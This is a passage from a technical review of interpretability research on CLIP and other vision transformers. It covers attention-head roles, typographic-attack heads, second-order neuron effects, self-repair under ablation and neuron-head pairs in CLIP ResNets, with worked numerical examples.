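The second term pushes each map towards a rotation, which preserves lengths. Without it, a map could stretch the colour direction and shrink the shape direction, making a shape head look like a colour head.

They tested the maps on DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet's class labels. They used TextSpan to describe each component twice, once with the model's own class vectors and once through CLIP. On average, 18.5% of the ten class names matched exactly, compared with 8% when a single map was used for all components. Some of the other names were close, but text labels are clearly less reliable for heads outside CLIP than for heads inside it.

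Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that heads and properties often don't match one to one, because a component may encode several properties and it may take several components to encode one property. In two of the larger models, Swin and MaxViT, single components did not respond strongly to any of the properties, but combinations of components could encode them.

The researchers therefore gave each component a score for each property. They took several texts for the property, such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern", projected the component's contribution and the whole representation onto the space of these texts, and correlated the two projections. When they averaged the ten components most specific to location, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose in all six models, from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP but only from 96.7% to 97.8% in DINOv2.

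Models also differ in how concentrated direct effects are in the last layers. When Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole layers with their averages, starting from the last layer, accuracy quickly fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2. In the four models trained on ImageNet, it reached zero only after more than half of the layers had been replaced, which the researchers attribute to many layers containing the same features. Restricting the analysis to four attention layers, as the 2023 study did, is therefore reasonable for CLIP but would miss much of the direct effect in the four ImageNet models.

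### Heads that read text

The typographic attacks of 2021 showed that a written word can override the object in a picture. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the components responsible in five OpenCLIP vision transformers. They put a wrong class name on each image and trained two linear classifiers, or probes, on the class token after every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually across layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the first half of the network, then rose sharply to over 99% at the final layer.

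Attention layers consistently raised the accuracy of the probes, while MLP layers tended to lower it. The researchers inferred that attention heads add the typographic information, and considered only heads from then on. The architecture largely guarantees that the gains come from attention, because an MLP layer processes each token separately and cannot move information from the patches to the class token. MLP neurons may still have detected the letters on the patch tokens before a head moved the result to the class token, but probes on the class token would not show that.

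To find the heads, Hufe and colleagues added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches fell on the text. If a head gives the class token a weight of 0.5, the text patches 0.3 and the other patches 0.2, its score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A few heads, all in the second half of the layers, had very high scores. The researchers removed heads in order of score, skipped those whose removal did not help against attacks, and stopped before accuracy on normal images fell by a full percentage point. The resulting sets contained at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

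They also changed the attention of these heads without removing them. Shifting attention from the patches to the class token made attacks less effective, and the reverse shift made them more effective. This is causal evidence that the heads carry the written word to the class token. Removing the heads raised accuracy by up to 22 points on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading words. Accuracy on ordinary images mostly fell by less than one point, but ViT-L lost 1.7 points on a set of aircraft photographs.

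A high attention score shows that a head attends to a patch, but not what information it extracts. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, therefore trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder that splits each head's output into features. They call these features "neurons", although they are learned directions and not units of CLIP. They gave each head one score for how similar CLIP rates the images that activate a feature, and another for whether text patches or other patches support the feature more. In the last fifth of the layers, the two scores pointed to similar heads, since heads whose features depended on text also tended to have dissimilar activating images that shared only the written words.

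Liu and colleagues then moved all the attention of the selected heads away from the patches. The table gives average accuracy for the object across five sizes of CLIP, on normal images and on three sets of attacked ones:

| Heads selected by | Normal images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Hufe and colleagues' method | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
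| Similarity of activating images | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Dependence on text patches | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

Liu and colleagues selected only the heads with extreme scores and left intermediate ones unassigned, so the results don't imply that every late head either reads text or recognises objects. One variant suppresses a head only when its contribution is unusually large. In ViT-bigG/14, the largest model, it reduced the loss on normal images from 2.9 points to 0.4. This suggests that the selected heads also help with normal images.

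### Heads in language models that take images as input

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, applied a similar idea to models that generate text. Their candidate directions are the rows of the unembedding matrix, which contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary and which the model uses to choose the next token. Like TextSpan, the algorithm repeatedly selects the direction that fits a head's outputs best across many examples. After each selection, it recalculates the coefficients of all the directions chosen so far. (*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which has a chapter based on this work, notes the relation to TextSpan.)

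To find heads for colour, Basile and colleagues allowed only colour words and ranked heads by the share of their variance these words explained. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a later version of LLaVA. With 16 heads reversed, the model's captions contained almost no colour words, while a measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. For example, a caption that had described "a small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" no longer mentioned the sweater's colour. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five increased the number of colour words by more than 60%.

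Reversing the same number of random heads in the same layers had much less effect on image classification, so the selected heads matter more. But reversing a head has a larger effect than removing it. If a head adds 2 to the score of "pink", removing it lowers the score by 2, while reversing it lowers the score by 4 because the head now subtracts 2. The experiment therefore shows that reversing these heads can suppress colour words, but it doesn't show that the model needs them to name a colour.

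The selected heads also differed between tasks, but two datasets of digits shared many heads, as did two datasets of satellite and aerial images. Reversing heads chosen for digits also lowered accuracy on traffic signs, perhaps because signs contain numbers.

### How stable and how exclusive are head roles?

Researchers usually infer a head's role, such as "colour", from the first five of the 60 texts used to reconstruct its output. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) made this judgement more systematic with a Concept Consistency Score, which measures how well a head's texts fit a single label. But even five consistent texts may account for only part of the variance in the head's output, so a head with a high score may also do other things.

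Several heads can also share a property. In ViT-L/14, colours fill the lists of at least four heads in layers 21 and 22, and places fill those of at least three. Removing one colour head might therefore change little, for the same reason that removing one of several similar neurons changes little. The Waterbirds results come from removing groups of heads, so they provide little evidence about any single head in a group.

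There is better evidence that certain kinds of heads recur. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes heads without using any images. It splits a head's weight matrix $W_{VO}$ into pairs of directions. In each pair, the head reads from a token along one direction and writes to the output along the other. The pairs with the largest singular values, which measure how strongly the head amplifies what it reads, define its main functions. This method also found heads for colours, locations and written text, so these roles are not just a product of the images that researchers chose for TextSpan. It found similar heads in other vision-language models, although that comparison was qualitative.

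The importance of a head's role also depends on the task. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) relates the specialisation of heads to the principal components of their outputs, which are the directions in which those outputs vary most. The paper's method improved CLIP's matching of images and texts by rescaling individual components within heads. This treats each head as a set of directions that may be useful for different things. According to the paper, the method should fail if no existing component contains the information a task requires.

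## 2024: The effect of a neuron through later attention heads

In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues studied the neurons that their earlier decomposition had left out. They measured each neuron's second-order effect, which is its contribution to the image embedding through later attention heads, and used this effect to describe the neuron in words.

### Why direct effects and ablation revealed little

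The same researchers had found in 2023 that the direct effect of an MLP layer in CLIP is nearly constant across images. A neuron's direct effect is therefore of little use for telling images apart.

The indirect effect is often small even for neurons that contribute a lot, partly because of redundancy. Suppose five neurons each add 1 to the score for "dog", and "dog" leads the next class by 3. Removing any one of them leaves the classification unchanged, while removing all five changes it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measured redundancy among attention heads in models that answer questions about images. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed some of the answers, and for 85.5% of these no single head was enough to cause the change. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Ablating single heads still moved the scores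 by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so counting only changed answers misses real contributions.

Another reason is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer at a time and compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the most likely next word. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that word's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Ablating a layer that had directly added 2.0 to the score would thus reduce the score by only about 0.6.

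Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text. They found that later components rarely reversed the whole drop in score, that the amount restored varied greatly from word to word, and that the score sometimes rose above its original value. Possibly 30% of the repair came from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. For example, suppose a head contributes 2, everything else contributes 8, and the divisor is 5, so the score is 2.0. Without the head, the score would be 1.6 if the divisor stayed the same. But removing the head also makes the residual stream smaller. If the divisor falls to 4.6, the score is 1.74, so about a third of the drop is reversed without any other component changing its output.

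Gandelsman and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues to explain why ablation obscures the roles of neurons in CLIP. They are extrapolating from whole layers of a language model to neurons in an image encoder. However, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) provides separate evidence of redundancy in image transformers. It found that representations were highly correlated across many late blocks, and that removing MLP layers did less harm than removing the same number of attention layers.

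### Calculating the second-order effect

The term $a_i^{l,n}w^{l,n}$ that neuron $n$ in layer $l$ adds to token $i$ is still part of the token's vector when the vector reaches an attention head in a later layer $l'$. With the attention weights $\alpha_i^{l',h}$ held fixed, the head's output is linear in the token vectors, so one can follow the neuron's term alone. To the class token, head $h$ passes on $\alpha_i^{l',h}a_i^{l,n}W_{VO}^{l',h}w^{l,n}$ from token $i$. Adding these terms over all tokens and all later heads, and projecting the sum into the joint embedding space with $P$, gives the second-order effect for an image $I$:

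$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\underbrace{\sum_{i=0}^{K}\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\,a_i^{l,n}(I)}_{\text{one number per head}}\Big)\;\underbrace{P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}}_{\text{fixed vector}}$$

The number in brackets is the neuron's activation averaged over tokens, weighted by the head's attention, so it depends on the image. The vector after it depends only on CLIP's parameters and differs for each later head.

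Take an image with two patches and a neuron followed by two heads:

| Token | Neuron's activation | Attention of head A | Attention of head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Patch 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Patch 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For head A, the weighted activation is 0 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3. For head B, it is 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the fixed vectors are (1, 0) for head A and (0.8, 0.6) for head B, the second-order effect is

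$$1.3\,(1,0)+0.5\,(0.8,0.6)=(1.7,\,0.3)$$

The neuron is inactive on the class token, so its direct effect is zero and its whole contribution comes through the heads.

Suppose the weighted activations for another image are 0.2 and 1.0. The effect is then (1.0, 0.6), which points in a different direction. The neuron adds to the residual stream along a single line, but each head maps that line to a different direction, and the image determines how much each head passes on. A single direction in the joint embedding space therefore only approximates the neuron's effect.

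A real model has more heads to add up. ViT-B/32, the CLIP model that Gandelsman and colleagues studied most closely, has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, with 12 heads each. A neuron in layer 8 reaches the output through the 36 heads in layers 9 to 11. As in 2023, the researchers treated layer normalisation as a fixed rescaling for each image and divided its constant terms equally among the components. That division is arbitrary, but it has little effect on experiments that subtract averages.

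### Which layers and images matter

To find out where second-order effects matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of all neurons, one layer at a time, with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet training images, then measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. In ViT-B/32, accuracy fell most for layers 8, 9 and 10.

These layers come just before layers 9 to 11, the attention layers with the largest direct effects. This is expected because a neuron's second-order effect reaches the output as part of a later head's direct effect. Neurons in layer 11 have no attention layer after them, so their second-order effect is zero by definition. Neurons in early layers may be important even if their second-order effect is small. They may detect edges or textures that later neurons combine into objects, and the second-order effect does not include that route.

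The researchers then limited the ablation to some of the images. For each neuron, they ranked the images by the length of the vector $\phi_n^l(I)$. Replacing the neuron's effect with its average hardly changed accuracy when they left out the images with the longest vectors, but reduced it significantly when they did this for only the 100 images with the longest vectors. They concluded that each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images.

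The layer as a whole is less selective than its individual neurons. Each MLP layer in ViT-B/32 has 3,072 neurons, so if every neuron matters for 2% of images, an average image depends on about 61 neurons in each layer. Ranking images by second-order effect also gives different results from the lists of most activating images that earlier researchers used to label neurons. A neuron can be very active on a patch that later heads do not attend to, so the image ranks high by activation and low by second-order effect.

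The same pattern appeared for ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. It was weaker in ViT-L/14, a larger model trained on the public LAION dataset, where the largest drop in accuracy was smaller and the effects were spread over more layers. The other properties still held.

One possible reason is that neighbouring layers in ViT-L/14 do similar work, so removing one at a time understates what they contribute together. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found this in an image model that combines attention with another mechanism for mixing tokens. Removing all blocks of one type reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Another possibility is that more of the information in ViT-L/14 travels along longer routes. Ablating several of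 its layers together would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why second-order ablation does more damage

The comparison with the indirect effect is the most surprising result. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated all neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 in both ways. They also calculated how much of the variance in each effect lies along its first principal component, the direction in which the effect varies most across images:

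| Effect | Accuracy after ablation | Variance along the first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Ablating the indirect effect did much less damage than ablating the second-order effect, even though the indirect effect includes the second-order effect and all other routes. The difference must come from what happens in the rest of the network, not from redundancy within layer 9, because the researchers removed all of that layer's neurons at once.

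The researchers attribute the difference in accuracy to self-repair. When they change the activations and recompute everything after them, later layers can make up for part of the loss. Second-order ablation keeps everything else at its value in the intact model, so nothing can compensate. On this view, the lower accuracy under second-order ablation is a better measure of how much the neurons contribute.

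Research on language models suggests another reading. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of what looks like self-repair is opposition that was already present before the intervention. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true, and identified one or two neurons in each that carry about half of the total effect on the verdict. They changed the activations of these neurons in steps, from the normal value to the value for the opposite statement, and measured how later components responded. For 68 of 81 later directions, the contribution to the verdict changed in proportion to the change in the neurons. Of these 68 directions, 52 worked against the neurons. Weakening the neurons' signal also weakened this opposition, which looks like repair.

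If CLIP contains such counterweights, the second-order ablation would overstate the loss. Suppose a layer's neurons add 3 to the correct class's score through later heads, and later neurons subtract 2 in response. Replacing that layer's activations and recomputing removes both effects, so the score falls by 1. The second-order ablation removes only the 3, so the score falls by 3.

Ahmad and colleagues tested no vision models, and they chose directions whose weights are connected to words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights among ordinary neurons could be quite different. But their explanation fits the two accuracy figures as well as self-repair does. An experiment on CLIP could distinguish the two explanations by changing a layer's activations gradually. A counterweight would respond in proportion from the start, while a backup would stay at its normal level until much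 of the signal was gone.

Ablation can also lower accuracy because the disturbance is large. Kousar and Zia compared each ablation with a control that added a change of the same size, but with its coordinates shuffled so that it was unrelated to what the block computed. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control, but in their hybrid model the two had nearly the same effect. The same control for CLIP's layer 9 would show how much of the fall in accuracy to 29.6% depends on the content of the neurons' contributions.

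The second-order effect is still a sensible basis for describing neurons, because it captures what a neuron adds to the embedding. But it predicts poorly how the output would change without that neuron, which the indirect effect measures.

### One direction for each neuron

To compare a neuron with texts, Gandelsman and colleagues needed a single vector for it. They took the images with the largest second-order effects and used the first principal component of these effects as the neuron's direction, $r_n^l$. The approximation is

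$$\phi_n^l(I)\approx x_n^l(I)\,r_n^l+b_n^l$$

where $b_n^l$ is the neuron's average effect and $x_n^l(I)$ measures how far the effect for this image extends along the direction.

Replacing the second-order effects of every neuron in a layer with this approximation barely reduced ImageNet accuracy. This seems to conflict with the table, where the 48.2% for layer 9 means that more than half of the variance lies in other directions.

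The toy neuron from above shows how both can be true. Its effects were (1.7, 0.3) and (1.0, 0.6). If we leave out the constant $b$ and use a direction parallel to (3, 1), the approximation gives (1.62, 0.54) and (1.08, 0.36). The errors are perpendicular to that direction, so a text that points along (3, 1) has the same dot product with the approximation as with the original. For a text that points along (0, 1), the dot product for the first image changes from 0.3 to 0.54. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so errors in directions that don't separate the leading classes don't affect it.

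Errors from different neurons also partly cancel. If 100 neurons each contribute a vector of length 1 in the same direction, the sum has length 100. If their errors also have length 1 but point in unrelated directions, the sum of the errors has a length of only about 10. The researchers also replaced one layer at a time, so the rest of the network still contributed normally.

The accuracy test thus supports the directions as a summary of the combined effect of a layer's neurons. It is much weaker evidence about a particular neuron on a particular image, where a large part of the effect may lie in a different direction. Bu and Gandelsman later said that whole-neuron effects are hard to interpret because they mix several heads, and studied the path through each head separately.

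The single direction still fits second-order effects far better than indirect effects, for which it captures only 11.0% of the variance. Changing a neuron's activation changes many later neurons and attention weights, and these changes affect the output differently from one image to the next.

### Describing a neuron with up to 128 texts

Because $r_n^l$ lies in the joint embedding space, one can write it approximately as a weighted sum of text embeddings:

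$$r_n^l\approx\sum_j\gamma_j\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

Here $M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$ is the embedding of text $t_j$, and all but a few of the weights $\gamma_j$ are zero. Gandelsman and colleagues selected the texts with orthogonal matching pursuit. Like the algorithm in *Head Pursuit*, it picks one text at a time and recalculates all the weights after each choice, but it fits a single vector. The weights can be negative.

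For example, a neuron might have direction (2, 1), with three candidate texts: "limousine" at (0.8, 0.6), "yacht" at (1, 0) and "car" at (0, 1). The dot products are 2.2, 2 and 1, so the algorithm chooses "limousine" with a weight of 2.2. The remainder, (0.24, −0.32), aligns most strongly with "car", in the negative direction. After the algorithm recalculates both weights, the neuron's direction is exactly 2.5 × "limousine" − 0.5 × "car".

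Although "car" has a negative weight, the neuron's direction has a positive dot product with "car", so its effect moves the embedding towards cars. The weight is negative only because "limousine" already contains more of "car" than the neuron does. The weights describe how to build the vector from these particular texts, so checking whether the neuron supports a concept requires the dot product.

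The researchers used three pools of texts: the 10,000 and the 30,000 most common English words, and about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT had written for the ImageNet classes. These are some of the texts with the largest weights:

| Neuron | From the image descriptions | From the 30,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | + falling snowflakes, + extreme weather, − bucket on a construction site | + snowy, + frost, + closings, + advent |
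| 391 | + wooden sled, + wooden cutting board, − syringe and surgical mask | + woodworking, + cedar, + heirloom, − swelling |
| 2914 | + stretch limousine, + pinstriped suit, + a Bullmastiff's neck folds | + motorhome, + yacht, + cirrus, + cabriolet |
| 974 | − race, − running dog, + hammerhead shark | + runners, + races, − dolphin |

Both pools give the same subject for neuron 4 (snow) and neuron 391 (wood). They also give the same subject for neuron 974, but with opposite signs. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so separate calculations can return opposite directions, which would explain the reversal.

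To test the descriptions, the researchers replaced the direction of every neuron in layer 9 with that neuron's weighted sum of texts, then measured accuracy on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images. They tried between 4 and 128 texts per neuron. With 128, accuracy came close to the original model's.

It is doubtful that 128 texts explain a neuron, for the same reason as with TextSpan's 60 texts per head. In the 512 dimensions of ViT-B/32's joint embedding space, 128 random directions would on average account for a quarter of a random vector's squared length, and an algorithm that can choose from nearly 30,000 candidates will do considerably better. Full descriptions worked better than single words in small sets, but this advantage disappeared as the sets grew, as would be expected if the number of texts mattered more than their meaning in large sets. All three pools contained real texts,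 so this test lacks the comparison with random vectors that supported TextSpan's descriptions.

People also don't read all 128 texts for a neuron. The published examples list only the top four, which don't by themselves restore accuracy to nearly its original level. The better evidence for these four is that they generally match the images on which the neuron has the largest second-order effects. However, the researchers judged this match themselves on a selection of neurons, so it has the same weakness as the hand-made labels of 2021.

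Gandelsman and colleagues also concluded from the lists that neurons are polysemantic. The number of texts cannot show this, because a sum of 128 texts will name many things for any neuron. The images are more convincing. Those with the largest effects for neuron 2914 include both cars and boats, and further concepts appear when the top 50 images are examined instead of the top 10. Even so, a limousine, a yacht, a cabriolet and a pinstriped suit could all belong to a single theme of wealth, although the folds on a Bullmastiff's neck could not. The decomposition does not determine whether a neuron has one broad concept or several separate ones, so this remains a matter of judgement.

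The same descriptions can be combined to describe an image. The researchers selected the layer 9 neurons whose effect on a picture was above their own 98th percentile and added up the weights of their texts. The words with the highest totals were related to the picture's objects and setting. Between 29 and 59 neurons passed the cutoff for each published example, close to the expected average of 61. The top word for each picture came from only one or two of these neurons.

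### Adversarial images from shared neurons

If one neuron contributes to two unrelated concepts, an object associated with one could cause CLIP to detect the other. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this by generating pictures of one class together with other objects that neuron descriptions link to a second class. They then had CLIP classify each picture as one of the two classes. They used 100 neurons from layers 8 to 10 and removed by hand any pictures that showed the second class or lacked the first.

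For comparison, they chose the added objects in three other ways: from the descriptions of 100 random neurons, from descriptions based on indirect effects, and by looking for words whose text embeddings resemble the difference between the two classes. The table shows how many of 100 pictures CLIP misclassified, averaged over three runs:

| Pictured class → wrong class | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
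|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Second-order effects gave the highest rate in all five tasks. The advantage is clear for dogs and for ships mistaken for trucks, where the results varied by less than one picture between runs. For birds, the standard deviations were 4.5 with second-order effects and 2.9 with similar words, so the difference of 3 pictures could be due to chance.

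The comparison with similar words matters most because that method uses CLIP's text encoder without any information about neurons. If the added objects confused the model only because they resemble the wrong class in CLIP's text space, similar words should have worked as well. They worked less well, so the neuron descriptions contain additional information about which objects confuse the model.

The results do not confirm the proposed mechanism, however, because the researchers changed the images rather than the neurons, as in the typographic attacks of 2021. Heatmaps showed that the added objects contributed most to the wrong classification, but they don't identify the neurons responsible. A direct test would be to remove the selected neurons and check whether CLIP then classifies the pictures correctly. Most of the pictures also failed to mislead CLIP, so a shared neuron is usually too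 weak to outweigh the picture's main object.

### Locating objects with groups of neurons

A neuron's activations on the patches of an image form a rough map of where its concept appears. To outline an object, Gandelsman and colleagues chose the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest absolute dot products with the class name. They averaged these neurons' activation maps, rescaled the average to between 0 and 1, and counted every patch above 0.5 as part of the object.

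| Method | Pixels classified correctly | Mean intersection over union | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 69.6% | 49.8% | 80.0% |
| Direct effects by patch (2023) | 76.5% | 58.1% | 84.1% |
| Groups of 200 neurons | 78.1% | 59.0% | 84.9% |

The middle row is the researchers' earlier method, listed in the comparison as TextSpan. It tends to highlight the parts of an object that most help to identify it, while the neuron maps cover more of the whole object. This is likely because the direct effects depend on where the last heads attend, and once a head attends to a dog's face, attending to its back adds little. A neuron processes every patch separately and can be active on all of them.

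The improvement of 0.9 points in intersection over union is small. For the direct-effect method, the 2023 study reported a value 3.6 points lower than the later comparison did, so the model and setup can matter more than which of the two methods is used. The second-order effect only determines which neurons enter the group, and the map comes from ordinary activations. A comparison with maps from 200 randomly chosen neurons would show how much this selection contributes.

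### What the fixed parts leave out

The second-order effect measures a neuron's influence along paths that pass through exactly one later attention head. It excludes longer paths, such as those where one head copies the neuron's output to another patch and a later head reads it from there. It also excludes two kinds of influence that Gandelsman and colleagues list as open problems.

The second-order effect leaves out a neuron's influence on attention itself. Heads compute their attention weights from the token vectors, so a neuron can change where a later head attends. For example, a neuron that is active on a dog's face might raise a head's attention to that patch from 0.1 to 0.5. The head would then pass on five times as much of what other neurons added to the patch. The second-order effect uses the final weight of 0.5 for every neuron, so it credits those other neurons with the larger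 contributions. It credits the neuron that caused the increase only for the vector that neuron added, which may be close to zero.

The other is the influence of neurons on each other. In the researchers' adversarial images, for example, a neuron that moves the embedding towards "dog" may stay inactive when another neuron moves it towards "frog". Even if each neuron's description is correct, the descriptions may not predict what the two neurons do when a picture contains cues for both.

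## 2025: Neuron-head pairs, and neurons that change attention

The second-order effect combines a neuron's contributions through all later attention heads and treats the attention weights as fixed. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) instead followed a neuron's path through each head separately in CLIP's ResNet. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found neurons that influence the attention weights of later heads.

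### One line for each neuron-head pair

Bu and Gandelsman worked mainly with RN50x16, a CLIP ResNet with 3,072 neurons in its last convolutional layer and 48 heads in its attention-pooling layer. That makes 147,456 neuron-head pairs.

Each token that enters the pooling layer is a list of neuron activations. The matrix $W_{VO}^h$ of head $h$ therefore has one row per neuron, and multiplying a token by the matrix means multiplying each activation by its row and adding up the results. This turns the image embedding into a sum over neurons, heads and tokens:

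$$M(I)=c+\sum_{n}\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{K}\alpha_i^{h}(I)\,\big(z_i^{n}(I)+p_i^{n}\big)\Big)\,W_{VO}^{h,n}$$

Here $z_i^n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on token $i$, $p_i^n$ is the position information for that token, $\alpha_i^h$ is the attention weight, $W_{VO}^{h,n}$ is the row of head $h$ that belongs to neuron $n$, and $c$ is a constant vector.

Only the number in the large brackets depends on the image. Suppose it is 2.6 for one image and 0.5 for another, and the row is (1, 0). The pair then contributes (2.6, 0) and (0.5, 0), which lie on the same line. If the same neuron contributes (0, 1) and (0, 2) through a second head, its totals are (2.6, 1) and (0.5, 2), which point in different directions.

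The equation implies that one direction is enough for each pair, even in a network with random weights, though Bu and Gandelsman report this as an experimental finding. The position information doesn't change this, because it affects the number in the brackets and not the row. In CLIP's code, which the software library Backprop reproduces, the layer also adds fixed bias vectors to the values and to the output. Since a head's attention weights sum to one, these biases add the same vector $c$ for every image.

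The informative result is how much accuracy the model loses with only one direction per neuron. Bu and Gandelsman replaced all contributions with approximations and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet:

| Directions used | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
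| Three per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |

A neuron in RN50x16 has 48 rows, one for each head, yet using a single direction instead lowers performance by only 3.8 points. For many neurons, a few heads may provide most of the contribution, or the rows may be similar.

Representing each neuron with one direction had barely reduced performance in the vision transformer, but Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of only one layer at a time, while the rest of the network contributed normally. In the ResNet, the replacement affects everything in the embedding that varies between images. The two results therefore don't show that ResNet neurons need more directions than transformer neurons do.

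### How many pairs matter

Bu and Gandelsman measured the length of each pair's contribution on 1,000 images and ranked each pair by the average of its largest lengths. They kept the highest-ranked pairs and replaced every other pair's contribution with its average. Keeping 20% of the pairs lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Keeping 10% of the pairs gave an accuracy nearly 38 points higher than keeping 10% of the neurons.

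Both 10% selections contain about 14,700 paths from a neuron through a head. Selecting whole neurons is more restrictive, so pairs should have some advantage. The size of the gap suggests that the important paths belong to many neurons, each of which matters mainly through some of its heads. A fifth of the pairs is still about 29,500, nearly ten times the number of neurons and far too many for a person to examine.

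The researchers also described each pair's direction as a weighted sum of common English words, as Gandelsman and colleagues had done for neurons. With 64 words per pair, accuracy was higher than with descriptions of whole neurons. This comparison favours the pairs, because 64 words for each of 48 pairs amount to 3,072 words per neuron.

### Butterflies and butterfly clothing

Neuron 624 contributes most to images of butterflies, and the top words for its direction are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". Its path through head 21 contributes most to images of clothing with butterflies on it. The top word for this neuron-head pair is "butterfly", while the texts for head 21 as a whole are "slr", "vantage" and "jetta". In the other published examples too, the top images for a pair resembled those for its neuron but not those for its head.

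Bu and Gandelsman call "butterfly clothing" a sub-concept of the neuron's concept. According to the equation, however, the pair moves the embedding along the same line for every image, and the researchers found that this line is much closer to the text "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". Clothing affects only how far the pair moves the embedding, which depends on how strongly head 21 attends to the places where the neuron is active. So "butterfly clothing" describes the pair's input rather than its output, which is better described as "butterfly". Perhaps head 21 tends to attend to clothes or people. One could test this with pictures of clothes without butterflies.

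To look for more sub-concepts, the researchers randomly selected six neurons from thirty whose directions closely matched an English word. ChatGPT compared the top images for each pair with those for its neuron, and the researchers then inspected about five of the 48 pairs per neuron. They found several sub-concepts for all six neurons. With 48 sets of images per neuron, the images in some sets might share a theme by chance. Comparing the sets with random selections from each neuron's top images would show how often this happens.

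Many pairs also remain polysemantic. As a rough measure of this, Bu and Gandelsman calculated how widely the CLIP embeddings of each neuron's or pair's top ten images are spread. Far more pairs than neurons had closely clustered images, but there are 48 times as many pairs, so the count doesn't show that a larger share of pairs is specific. The ten images also came from a set of only 1,000, about one for each ImageNet class, so even a pair that responds only to butterflies would have other things among its top ten.

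### Locating objects and tracking changes in a dataset

Bu and Gandelsman used the pairs to divide photographs into regions and assign each region to a class. For each class, they selected the 20,000 pairs whose directions were closest to the class name. They multiplied two maps for each pair, one of the neuron's activations and one of how well the head's contribution from each location matched the name, and then added up the products. On PASCAL Context, a dataset of everyday scenes, they compared this with using only one kind of map and with MaskCLIP, an earlier method:

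| Method, all with RN50x16 | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|
| Neuron maps only | 16.5% |
| MaskCLIP | 22.8% |
| Head maps only | 24.7% |
| Neuron maps multiplied by head maps | 26.2% |

More than half of the improvement over MaskCLIP comes from the head maps alone. Selecting only the 100 closest pairs gave 20.0%, so the result depends on combining many pairs, most of which are weakly related to the class. The best method for CLIP's vision transformers reached 40.1%.

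The second application was tracking how a dataset changes. For photographs of cars from different years, the researchers chose the five pairs closest to "yellow" and the five closest to "convertible", and measured how much these pairs contributed to the length of the image embedding. The average correlation with the true labels was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". A useful baseline would be the similarity between the whole image embedding and the word "yellow", which requires no neuron analysis.

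Bu and Gandelsman's method covers only the last convolutional layer, but one can also define neuron-head pairs in a vision transformer. The second-order effect of a neuron in layer 8 of ViT-B/32 is the sum of 36 pairs, one for each later head, and each pair has a fixed direction. The directions in *From Weights to Concepts* are also fixed, but they come from a head's weights alone.

### Why neurons looked important in 2021 and unimportant in 2023

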